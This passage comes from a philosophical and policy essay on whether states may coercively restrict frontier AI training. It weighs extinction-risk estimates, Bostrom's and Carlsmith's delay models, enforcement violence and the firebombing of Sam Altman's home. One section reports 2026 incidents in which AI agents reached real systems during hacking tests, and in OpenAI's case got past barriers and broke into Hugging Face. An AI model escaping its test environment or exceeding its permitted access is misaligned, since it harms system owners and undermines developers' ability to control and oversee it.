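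Other estimates run from almost zero to near certainty. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction below 0.01%. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 0.38%. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods.

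These people were answering different questions, so averaging their figures would make little sense. Hubinger's estimate covers one decade and the forecasters' covers most of a century, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume that somebody builds superintelligence. The two surveys are also old. The superforecasters gave AI only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. People who misjudged the speed of progress may still be right about the danger, but their low figure deserves less trust than it did in 2022. A newer survey shows what researchers want done, which is different from how large they think the risk is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

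Shendruk objects that figures like Hubinger's have no data behind them and sound more scientific than they are. She is right that nobody can calculate a rate from past extinctions. A figure of 10% summarises someone's judgement, and a legislature would be wrong to treat it as a measurement. But the lack of data is not evidence that the risk is small. A legislature is left with a range of figures that informed people find believable. Most of the arguments for coercion would succeed at some values in that range and fail at others.

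### The incidents of 2026

There is better evidence about some of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the incidents in a letter asking AI companies to stop development. Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* that the incidents do not justify a pause.

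At Anthropic and Meta, the testers had mistakenly given the models internet access in exercises designed to run without it. Anthropic said its model treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Londoño concludes that the testers were at fault, not a rogue AI. He accepts that the OpenAI case was more serious, because the agents got past barriers that the testers had thought secure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Even so, he thinks the lesson is to build better test environments. He argues that a pause would take the strongest models away from the people who defend computer networks and let attackers with slightly weaker models catch up.

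Human error is a weak defence here. A hack harms the system's owner just as much if the AI agent responsible misunderstood its instructions, and a regulator has good reason to worry about developers who cannot reliably keep a model off the internet. A law could also require better test environments. However, the incidents are weak evidence about extinction, because the agents were carrying out tasks that people had set them and the companies regained control. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) likewise rejects the word "rogue" but accepts that the systems pose risks.

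Sanders also cited a Stanford team that had used AI to make new viruses. Londoño fairly points out that these viruses attack bacteria, including some that had become resistant to a natural virus, so they might one day cure infections that antibiotics cannot. But the research also shows that AI can already help design working viruses, as people who fear engineered epidemics had predicted.

### Resilience instead of restriction

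Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, take the danger of misuse seriously but oppose drastic limits on AI companies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations can change, and that resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defence.

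Kapoor and Narayanan explain what they oppose in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). An intervention becomes more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more of these features it has:

1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
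3. It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency decree.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is computer security. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet and teenagers could bring down large websites, companies paid people to report flaws, repaired their software faster, and used automated tools to find weaknesses before attackers did. Governments did not ration computers. Against biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not a terrorist had used AI. They expect attempts to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands to fail within months, because rivals quickly match the leaders and publish models that anyone can download. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner also accepts that misuse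 could kill very many people, but she thinks strictly controlling access would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

This is a strong case when it comes to misuse. If a dangerous ability will be widely available in a year regardless of the law, the most useful thing a government can do is prepare for it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at the patient cooperation between agencies that resilience requires. They also acknowledge that testing models before release could give defenders extra time, so a modest restriction and a resilience programme can support each other.

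Their argument is less convincing on loss of control. When an AI system breaks out of a laboratory, the developer is directly responsible, so a limit on the developer lacks the second feature. If an elected legislature passes the limit in the ordinary way, it also lacks the third. That leaves only the first, which the events at OpenAI have weakened. Resilience would still help, because a well-defended hospital network is harder for any intruder to enter, human or not, but the defences have to keep up with the attacker. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years and soon overcome the obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan rely on. Its forecasters have since shortened their timelines, and in November 2026 they thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kapoor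 and colleagues reply that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. In their own trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced. The disagreement about policy therefore depends largely on how fast AI will learn to do research without human direction.

### Bostrom's case against a long delay

Even someone who accepts the gravest warnings about AI has to weigh the harm that restricting it would do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the most detailed argument that this harm would be very great. Around 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure both. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will die of the disease without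 it, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. His simplest model assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, he supposes, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of further life. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it now raises life expectancy if

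(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Everything depends on the size of the prize. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure has attracted the most criticism, because a policy that killed almost everyone and gave the few survivors enormous lifespans could pass the same test. Bostrom does not present the figure as an acceptable risk. The model leaves out who gains, and it gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the next one. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying today. His later models account for this reluctance and for a preference for benefits that come sooner.

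These models also compare delays of different lengths, rather than only now and never. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In the models, long delays are best only if the initial risk is very high and safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. If research is fast, the work is soon finished, and if it achieves almost nothing, there is little point in waiting. In most of the other cases, the best delay is a few years or less.

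Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it and use it to help them. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for some months or perhaps a few years before full deployment. This conflicts with any ban on training, and it works only if developers can safely study a very capable system before they deploy it. The escape at OpenAI happened during this kind of study. If a system could break out while its makers were still testing it, a pause after building it might come too late.

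The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides only for himself, but a developer who launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including healthy people who would rather wait. Bostrom himself shows that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He argues that a society which gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore move faster. But hospitals do not operate on healthy people without their consent just because the average patient on the ward would benefit.

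Not everyone has the preferences built into the models, either. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the push to accelerate AI abhorrent, although at 58 he is in an age group that stands to gain a relatively large amount from it. Carlsmith notes that if Bostrom's account of self-interest were right, people should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives. Hardly anyone is, and this is not obviously a mistake.

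In his introductory note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the numbers. He says that the paper leaves out other important factors, including the risk to humanity's whole future, and that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### The break-even rule

Carlsmith accepts the structure of Bostrom's argument but thinks it supports a longer delay. On this argument, delay is justified as long as the danger from AI falls faster than other dangers add up.

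Let *r* be the chance that a superintelligence launched today kills everyone, and *s* the chance if the launch comes a year later. Let *b* be the background risk, the chance of dying during that year from something that a safe superintelligence would have prevented. Someone who launches today comes through with probability 1 − *r*. Someone who waits has to survive the year and then the launch, which has probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*). Waiting is better if

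(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*) > 1 − *r*,

which rearranges to *r* − *s* > *b*(1 − *s*). Since *s* is close to *r*, another year of delay pays when the risk from AI falls by more than about *b*(1 − *r*). The factor 1 − *r* is there because a death during the wait costs someone the future only if the launch would have succeeded.

Carlsmith puts an individual's background risk of death at 0.75% a year, since about 60 million of the world's eight billion people die annually. For civilisation, he uses 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, to cover catastrophes such as nuclear war and engineered epidemics. This is somewhat higher than the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%. The table shows how far a 20% risk from AI would have to fall in a year to justify waiting. The figures for the two age groups are typical of rich countries.

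| Whose survival | Background risk per year | Fall in AI risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0.06 percentage points |
| Civilisation | 0.1% | 0.08 percentage points |
| Average person, Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | 0.6 percentage points |
| Average person, Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | 2 percentage points |
| 80-year-old | 5% | 4 percentage points |

Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk by this much for some years, though maybe not for decades. If he is right, a delay of a few years is worthwhile even for the average person now alive. Binder (2021) anticipated both arguments in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* but reached the less comfortable conclusion that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should be willing to gamble more.

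Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Carlsmith comes from their different figures for the average person's annual risk of death. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people with 40 years left face the same risk every year, one in 40. But most of them will die late in life, and few will die next year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the population, so Carlsmith's 0.75% is clearly better for a short delay. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best delay under Bostrom's formula is then about eight months with a death rate of 2.5%, and more than eleven years with 0.75%. The second figure is too high, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but the best delay would still be a matter of years.

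### What the rule leaves out

The rule does not settle whose survival should count. If a pause reduced the risk from AI by 0.3 percentage points a year, it would be worthwhile for civilisation and for the student in the table, but not for the average person, let alone the 80-year-old. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations and considers ignoring them a glaring moral omission. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize and not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*, objects that counting every possible future person makes the billions now alive a rounding error. A legislature can avoid choosing between these views when a short pause passes both tests, but it would probably have to choose if the pause were to last several decades.

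The background risk may change as well. Existing AI systems could make biological attacks more likely, which would make waiting more dangerous. But the same systems might also speed up medical progress. Bostrom grants that if people became confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, though his conclusion is sensitive to that likelihood.

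The case for delay also depends on how much of the background risk a superintelligence would remove, and how soon. Kapoor and colleagues point out that clinical trials may hold medicine back more than drug discovery does. If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, *b* would be half as large, and so would the fall in AI risk needed to justify waiting.

Most importantly, the rule leaves out the ways a pause could go wrong, because it assumes that everyone obeys the pause and that it ends at the right moment. Bostrom lists many of them. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips might keep improving during the pause, making progress sudden and more dangerous when it ended. A temporary measure might become permanent, and some people fear that the system needed to enforce it would lead to permanent tyranny. Each of these would make the true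 fall in risk smaller or add a new danger, so a measure calculated to lower the risk by one percentage point may not lower it at all.

The rule excludes two common positions. We can't reject every delay because people are dying, since a delay may be expected to save more lives than are lost during it. Nor can we demand near certainty before lifting a pause. If the risk from AI had already fallen to 0.5%, another year could reduce it by at most 0.5 percentage points, which is less than the 0.75 points that the average person would need.

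### Who has to prove what

Since nobody can measure *r* or how fast it falls, the argument often becomes one about who bears the burden of proof. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that those who want a moratorium bear it, because governments do not pause most new technologies. She wrote that they should pause one only if the benefits of doing so clearly and significantly outweigh the costs.

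Belrose also thought that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Researchers learn to make AI safe by testing their ideas on real systems, and a pause would have left them with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The price of computing power was halving about every two and a half years. After a ten-year pause, developers could have bought 16 times as much for the same money, and the first models trained afterwards might have advanced too quickly for anyone to correct their faults.

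Later events support Belrose only in part. Researchers have learned things from the agents of 2026 that they could not have learned from GPT-4. But she also wrote that alignment was going well, and since then developers have built systems that broke out of their tests. Her worry about cheaper chips applies mainly to a pause that doesn't restrict hardware production.

Her premise is true of most new technologies but not of airliners, medicines and reactors, and Carlsmith would put the same burden on AI developers as on the makers of those products. People who put the burden on developers start from the fact that developers expose others to danger without their consent, while Belrose starts from the fact that a moratorium uses force. Each side treats its preferred policy as the default and expects the other to justify departing from it.

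Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the court, and the two can fall on different parties. AI developers have the models, the test results and the records of what went wrong, so it is reasonable to make them produce the evidence. The state is proposing to use force, so it should have to persuade a legislature or a court that the evidence is sufficient. How strong the evidence must be should depend on what the state wants to do. Concern among experts and a few serious incidents are enough to justify compulsory testing, which does little harm if the fears prove groundless. A global ban could lead to millions of deaths if the fears are wrong, so it needs much stronger evidence, including evidence that it would work.

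Sometimes both sides will have done their best and still nobody will know the answer. Feinberg's rule that a graver harm need not be as probable to justify restriction favours caution in such cases, as does the irreversibility of extinction. But the deaths of people who might have been cured without the delay are irreversible too. Caution is therefore a better argument for a short pause with a fixed end than for an indefinite one. A legislature can renew the short pause if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

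### Does delaying a cure harm the patient?

Matthew Barnett thinks supporters of a pause understate the harm it would do. If someone held a gun to a surgeon's head and stopped her from saving a patient, everyone would say the gunman had harmed the patient. In the same way, Barnett argues, a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medical progress harms the people who die for lack of a cure. He contrasts this with a scientist who decides not to work on the disease, because the government blocks help that others are willing to give.

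One reply is that slowing research fails to benefit people but does not harm them. If a government forced a scientist to retire a year before she would have discovered a cure, it would wrong the scientist. But the patients could not sue, because they had no right to her future work, and most people would blame the disease for their deaths. The use of force cannot be what separates harming from failing to benefit, because a surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation harms her patient without forcing anyone. The distinction matters because people normally demand a stronger justification for harming someone than for failing to help.

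Barnett answers that it makes no difference to a dead patient whether anybody can sue. He is right, and the reply he is answering also excuses governments too easily. Someone who ties up a lifeguard is partly responsible when a swimmer drowns, even if the swimmer had no contract with the lifeguard. Likewise, the state cannot escape responsibility for the foreseeable results of its coercion by blaming the disease.

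But the surgeon in Barnett's example is about to save a particular patient by a known method, and she endangers nobody else. Frontier developers may not find a cure, and their work may kill people who never agreed to it. A closer comparison would be a surgeon whose experimental anaesthetic has a one in ten chance of leaking and killing everyone in the city. Police would be right to stop her, even though they would be taking away the patient's chance of survival, because a patient's claim to treatment does not include a claim to risk everyone else's life. They would be wrong to stop her if the chance of a leak were one in a billion. Barnett accepts that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, so he cannot use the example to show that restrictions are unjustified without first establishing that it is.

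His argument does establish that deaths from delay should count fully in the calculation, whatever one calls them. A government that restricts frontier training therefore has a duty to limit the harm to patients, for instance by exempting existing medical AI and paying for faster clinical trials. Carlsmith observes that if such measures lowered the ordinary death rate, they would also strengthen the case for waiting, because fewer people would die during each further year of delay.

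## Does it count against a law that violence stands behind it?

Deaths from delayed cures are one harm of restricting AI, and the force needed to make people comply is another. People usually raise the enforcement objection as a quip, but the philosopher Michael Huemer has turned it into a careful argument.

### O'Rourke's gun and Carter's advice

In *Parliament of Whores* (1991), a satirical book about the American government, P. J. O'Rourke wrote that "all tax revenue is the result of holding a gun to somebody's head". His argument runs much like the story of the defiant AI company. A man who doesn't pay his taxes gets a fine. If he ignores the fine he goes to jail, and if he tries to escape a guard shoots him. *Civics from Hell* (1991), Reason's review of the book, also quotes the lesson O'Rourke drew, which is that whenever the government spends money on something, voters should ask whether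 they would kill their own mothers for it. This is a test for each item in the budget, and some items might pass it.

Stephen Carter, a law professor at Yale, gives similar advice in earnest. Capitol Fax's *Official violence for the bottom not for the top* (2014) quotes a column saying that he tells each new class "never to support a law they are not willing to kill to enforce". The students are puzzled, since hardly any laws carry the death penalty. Marginal Revolution's *Every law is violent* (2018) reproduces a passage in which Carter explains with the example of a builder who takes a deposit but breaks the contract by never building the house. A court orders him to pay damages. If he refuses, the sheriff seizes the builder's own house to sell it, and if the builder fights to keep it, the sheriff might have to shoot him.

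Carter was writing about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold during an arrest for selling loose, untaxed cigarettes. The politicians who had ordered a crackdown on such sales presumably did not want anyone to die, but Carter thinks even the law we like best carries some risk of a death like Garner's. He adds that this is "by no means an argument against having laws", but he wants legislators to be humbler about how many things they forbid.

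Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, applied the lesson to Santa Barbara, California. The city had just banned restaurants from handing out plastic straws. A second violation carried up to six months in jail, and each straw counted as a separate violation.

### Huemer's argument against authority

O'Rourke and Carter both allow that some laws are worth the risk. Huemer (2013) asks what gives a government the right to use force at all. In *The problem of political authority*, he calls the special authority people ascribe to the state a moral illusion.

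Huemer summarises the argument in a 2013 essay for the online debate forum Cato Unbound. Sam wants to help his poor nephews and nieces through a charity, so he demands money from his neighbours and locks anyone who refuses in a cage. Almost everyone thinks Sam is acting wrongly, including people who believe that the rich have a duty to give to the poor. Yet many of them support a government that taxes people to help the poor and jails those who won't pay. Huemer asks what makes the government different.

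The usual answer is that the state has political authority. Cato Unbound's *Moral Philosophy, Obligation, and Some Concerns* (2013), a reply to Huemer, explains that he divides this authority into two parts. Legitimacy is the right to make laws and enforce them by coercion. Political obligation is the duty of citizens to obey even commands they could ignore from a private person. Legitimacy matters more for AI law, because the main question is whether the state may force a company to obey.

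Huemer rejects the familiar explanations of where authority comes from. Some philosophers appeal to a social contract, but he never agreed to one. Others reply that he agreed by living in the country. He thinks this assumes that the state already has rights over the land, and compares it to a racketeer's claim that his victims agreed to pay him by staying in their own houses. He also doesn't think a majority vote creates authority, since five friends who want to rob you may not do so just because only three others are against it.

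The explanation Huemer takes most seriously is that without a government, people would be constantly at war with one another. He grants that coercion is sometimes necessary to prevent a disaster, but he allows only the minimum needed to prevent it. This might justify courts and laws against violence, but not farm subsidies or rockets to Mars.

Huemer is an anarchist who thinks competing protection agencies and private arbitrators could replace the police and the courts. His argument about authority requires us to judge officials by the moral standards we apply to everyone else, but he says it does not by itself require abolishing the state.

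### The objection in premises

According to Econlib (2013), Huemer challenges anyone who dislikes his conclusion to name the premise they reject. For a cap on AI training, the argument would run as follows:

1. A state may use force for some purpose only if a private person could rightly use force for the same purpose.
2. To enforce a cap on AI training, officials must be ready to use force against people who refuse to stop.
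3. A private person may not use force against people who are only running computers on their own premises.
4. Therefore, a state may not enforce a cap on AI training.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument has some intuitive appeal. If a group of worried citizens stormed a data centre with rifles, locked up the staff and took the chips, most people would call them armed robbers, even if they had voted on it beforehand. Supporters of a cap want police officers to do much the same thing.

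The second premise is true, as the story of the defiant company showed. Many philosophers would reject the first, including Kant, who held that only a public authority may enforce disputed rights. But a supporter of the cap can accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion, because the third premise is false as stated.

Suppose a man builds a machine in his garage and admits it has a 5% chance of flattening the town when he switches it on. The nearest police officer is hours away. His neighbours may surely unplug it, even though he is only running a machine on his own property, and hold him back if he tries to plug it in again. If the chance were one in a billion, they would have to leave him alone. Whether the third premise holds for AI therefore depends on how dangerous the training is, and people who raise the enforcement objection have to argue about that danger too.

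Huemer's standard would still limit a cap's scope and duration. The state could stop training runs large enough to be dangerous, but it could not use the same law to protect programmers' jobs, and it would have to lift the cap once the danger had passed. A libertarian who believed the most serious warnings about AI could accept such a law without giving up any principles.

### An objection to every law

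O'Rourke's remark is as true of laws against murder and theft as it is of taxes. A burglar who keeps resisting arrest may end up dead, and so may a trespasser who refuses to leave an AI company's data centre. If the violence behind a law were enough to condemn it, hardly any law would be acceptable. A critic who accepts other laws therefore has to say what else is wrong with a cap on AI training.

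Critics usually accept force against murderers and burglars, who attack other people or take their things, because the police who stop them are responding to a wrong that someone else began. A writer quoted in Outside the Beltway's *The Eric Garner Case Is About Excessive Force And Unequal Justice* thinks the police should interfere only with people who threaten the lives or property of others, and should not enforce "some dumb, petty regulation". This is a sensible way to tell good laws from bad ones, but it is close to Mill's harm principle, so whether it permits a cap on AI training depends on whether the training threatens people's lives.

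Taken literally, Carter's advice is also too strict. Hardly anyone would kill a builder over a deposit, but a country where nobody could enforce a contract would be poor. If the sheriff in Carter's example shoots the builder, he does it because the builder is fighting him, not because the builder kept the deposit. Supporters of contract law have to accept only a small chance that someone will die, much as supporters of a new bridge accept a small chance that a worker will fall from it. Carter probably means something like this, since he writes about the risk that an officer will go too far.

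### The noncentral fallacy

O'Rourke's remark applies to every law, but it sounds much more damaging when someone says it about a particular one. In 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander suggested an explanation, which he called the noncentral fallacy. Someone who commits it applies our feelings about the typical members of a category to an untypical one. For example, a man who opposes a statue of Martin Luther King might object that King was a criminal. King did knowingly break a law against protest marches, but people dislike criminals because they are thinking of muggers and bank robbers, and he had nothing important in common with them. *Defending the non-central fallacy* sets out to defend this pattern of argument.

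"Violence" works in a similar way. The word brings to mind something like a mugging, which differs from the enforcement of a cap in several respects:

| | A mugging | Enforcing a cap on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Can the target avoid it? | Rarely | Yes, by staying below the cap |
| Is the target endangering others? | No | Disputed |
| Who gets the money? | The mugger | The public treasury, if there is a fine |
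| Can the target appeal to a judge? | No | Yes, at most stages |
| Might someone get hurt? | Yes | Yes, if people resist |

As a commenter on *Defending the non-central fallacy* observes, naming the fallacy isn't enough to dismiss an argument; one also has to show that the argument stops being convincing once its pattern is clear. O'Rourke's remark loses most of its force when its pattern is clear, but Huemer's argument does not, because it relies on a specific similarity rather than an ugly word. Sam and the tax office both use threats to take money from people who never agreed to pay. Alexander accepts that such comparisons can usefully expose an inconsistency. He only asks that when someone gives a reason for treating the two cases differently, the person making the comparison answer that reason instead of repeating the word.

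Supporters of restrictions can make the opposite mistake. The phrase "safety standards" brings to mind seat belts and smoke alarms, so people may support AI safety standards without considering that breaking them could lead to prison.

### Predictable and avoidable force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, read O'Rourke's remark as a child and at first drew the libertarian lesson from it. He now wants an international ban on building superintelligence, enforced by supervising the chips much as Peter Barnett describes. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he openly calls this "an invocation of force", but he thinks there is a large moral difference between lawful force and other violence.

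In a well-run country, he argues, the state's violence is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a few sources, such as the city and the national government, whose rules ordinary people can learn. People who pay their taxes don't get shot, whereas a bandit's victims can't be sure that paying will keep them safe.

Predictability matters morally partly because, as Yudkowsky points out, it makes a great difference to the people who live under a threat of force. He admits that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it, but people can plan their lives without constant fear when the threat is predictable. Preventing such fear was also one of Nozick's reasons for prohibiting assaults. A clear threat also tends to hurt fewer people, because most people obey it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart added that someone who had a fair chance to obey the law has less to complain about when the state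 punishes him.

Some restrictions on AI meet this standard better than others. A cap stated as an amount of compute is easy to obey, since a company has to plan a large training run long in advance. The draft agreement that Peter Barnett describes would also restrict research into making dangerous models with less compute, and a researcher with a new training method might not know whether it was illegal until an official decided. The lawsuit in San Francisco raises a similar problem, because nobody reading California's Unfair Competition Law a few years ago could have learned that it might forbid training advanced AI. An injunction would at least tell the companies what to avoid from then on.

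But states can be capricious too. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay accepted the distinction between orderly and arbitrary force, but replied that it does not match the one between states and private groups. In the English Civil War, the reader argued, Parliament was justified in fighting Charles I because it was faithful to rules that the king was breaking. Modern states also make exceptions to their own rules, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to charge. A city lawyer in Santa Barbara tried to reassure people that criminal charges over straws would follow only repeated violations with aggravating circumstances, but a waiter's liberty would then depend on what a prosecutor considers aggravating. The force used to enforce a law can also be unpredictable. Garner could have foreseen that he might be arrested for selling cigarettes, but not that he would die as a result.

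Yudkowsky describes an ideal and says that not all countries live up to it, so the examples do not refute him. But they do mean that a law deserves the credit he gives it only if the officials who enforce it are predictable too.

Even a perfectly predictable law can be unjust. Yudkowsky mentions a peasant who must hand over two thirds of his harvest and gets little in return. A protection racket can also have clear rules and leave alone the shopkeepers who pay every week. Whether a law is just therefore also depends on what people must give up to avoid the violence. A company that obeys a cap on training gives up larger models but can go on selling its existing ones, a much smaller sacrifice than the peasant's. Yudkowsky says that a ban on smuggling chips to build an illegal superintelligence adds very little to the list of things most people must not do.

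His argument works better as a reply to developers than to patients. A developer can avoid the violence by obeying the law, but a patient who would have lived if a cure had come sooner has no such way to avoid the loss.

### What enforcement costs

The enforcement objection does not show that a cap on AI training is wrong, but it does draw attention to people legislators easily forget: those who die resisting arrest, officers who die making arrests, innocent people who are arrested, and children who lose a parent to prison.

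Commentators disagreed about what Garner's death showed. *The Eric Garner Case Is About Excessive Force And Unequal Justice* blames the way the police behaved. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that such deaths are also a predictable result of having too many regulations. Both explanations can be right, since better police officers would kill fewer people and having fewer petty laws would give bad officers fewer occasions to do so. Econlib grants that governments can enforce their laws without going to extremes, but warns that some enforcers will go to extremes anyway. Legislators should therefore judge a law by how real officers are likely to enforce it.

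Multiplying the number of confrontations a law causes by the chance that someone dies in each gives a rough estimate of how many people its enforcement kills. If a ban on selling some minor product led to 100,000 street arrests a year, and one in 100,000 ended in a death, the ban would kill one person a year and prevent very little harm. If a cap on AI training led to ten raids on data centres a year, and one in 1,000 ended in a death, the cap would kill one person a century. If the cap reduced the chance of human extinction by only one in a million, it would save, on average, 8,000 of the people now alive.

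These figures are invented, but the contrast between the two laws is probably real. The few companies that train frontier models have lawyers to argue for them, and their managers are unlikely to fight the police in the street. The balance would change if training dangerous models became so cheap that the police had to search people's homes, or if states went to war over a global ban. Otherwise, the violence needed to enforce a cap within one country is a small part of the harm the cap does. A long delay to medical progress could cause far more deaths, so a critic who cares about the harm to people should mostly argue about that delay.

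### Does belief in extinction license private violence?

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. No one was injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). The police arrested a 20-year-old Texan the same day. The authorities said he had written about the danger of AI to humanity and had come to San Francisco to kill Altman, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He faces state charges including attempted murder. HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026) also lists federal charges, including trying to destroy property with explosives.

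Prosecutors also say he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said at a hearing in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time.

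The headline of Lozano and Oyekanmi's (2026) article, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, called the suspect an "AI doomer", a common and often mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky, probably the best-known person with that reputation, wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after the attack. In it he answers opponents of AI regulation who, he says, argue that anyone who really believed AI would kill everyone would have to approve of violence against the people building it. Since such violence is unacceptable, they conclude that the belief must be false.

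The conclusion does not follow. A chemist who warns that a factory is poisoning a river may inspire somebody to burn the factory down, but that doesn't make the warning false. The more interesting question is whether the first step, that the belief justifies violence, is right.

Yudkowsky's main answer is that violence could not stop AI. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut his laboratory down tomorrow, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one company, others would buy its unused chips. No single researcher holds the secret of superintelligence, and a data centre in Iceland could produce one as well as a data centre in California. Stopping one coal-fired power station slightly reduces warming, but stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity. He thinks everyone would still die slightly later, and that only a law that applies everywhere could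 prevent this.

He also thinks that violence hurts its own cause by turning the public and politicians against it, and he cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often. In the best-known study, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. These campaigns were trying to overthrow governments, drive out occupiers or win independence, so the figures may not apply to campaigns to regulate an industry. One of Yudkowsky's readers, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80% confident that violent protests don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another reader objected that successful violent groups intimidate people into not calling them violent, which would distort the evidence.

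The futility of violence is a good reason for a desperate person not to use it, but it can't be the only reason. Many supporters of a pause, including Carlsmith, think that even a year's delay could be valuable, so they can't also say that a delay is worthless when someone achieves it by violence. If an attack on a laboratory would slow down AI by a year, they need some other reason to condemn it.

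There are good reasons to reject private violence. The neighbours of the man with the dangerous machine could act because the police were hours away and he was about to switch it on. Altman was at home, in a city with police, courts and elected representatives. A private attacker also acts as judge in his own case, deciding a question on which experts disagree without hearing the other side. And he endangers bystanders, such as the security guard at Altman's house. In 2008 Yudkowsky himself argued that people should keep to rules against such acts even when breaking them seems to serve the greater good, because they are prone to deceive themselves about when it does.

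The charge would also apply to some opponents of a pause, who think superintelligence could soon prevent most deaths. By the same logic, they would have to approve of attacks on regulators who delayed it. Almost nobody thinks they approve of such attacks, or that this implication makes their hopes for medicine false.

Huemer's followers have a harder time objecting to private violence than most supporters of AI law do. If a state may do only what a private person may do, then a private person may in principle do whatever a state may, including stopping a dangerous training run by force. Huemer's followers can still condemn such an attack as unnecessary and reckless, but they can't object, as people who believe in legitimate government can, that the attacker had no authority to enforce anything. The slogan that all law is violence makes it harder to see the difference between asking a legislature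 for a ban and throwing a firebomb. Yudkowsky complains that some of his critics claim not to see it.

Another version of the charge is that warnings of extinction are a kind of "stochastic terrorism", because if enough people hear them, an unstable person will eventually act on them. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders of a movement have some responsibility to ask their followers to behave, and says they do ask. But he thinks a society that stayed silent about every danger that might upset a madman would be foolish. He seems right, since the same rule would silence people who warn about climate change or abortion. However, a speaker who encouraged people to attack someone could not defend himself by pointing out that the danger was real.

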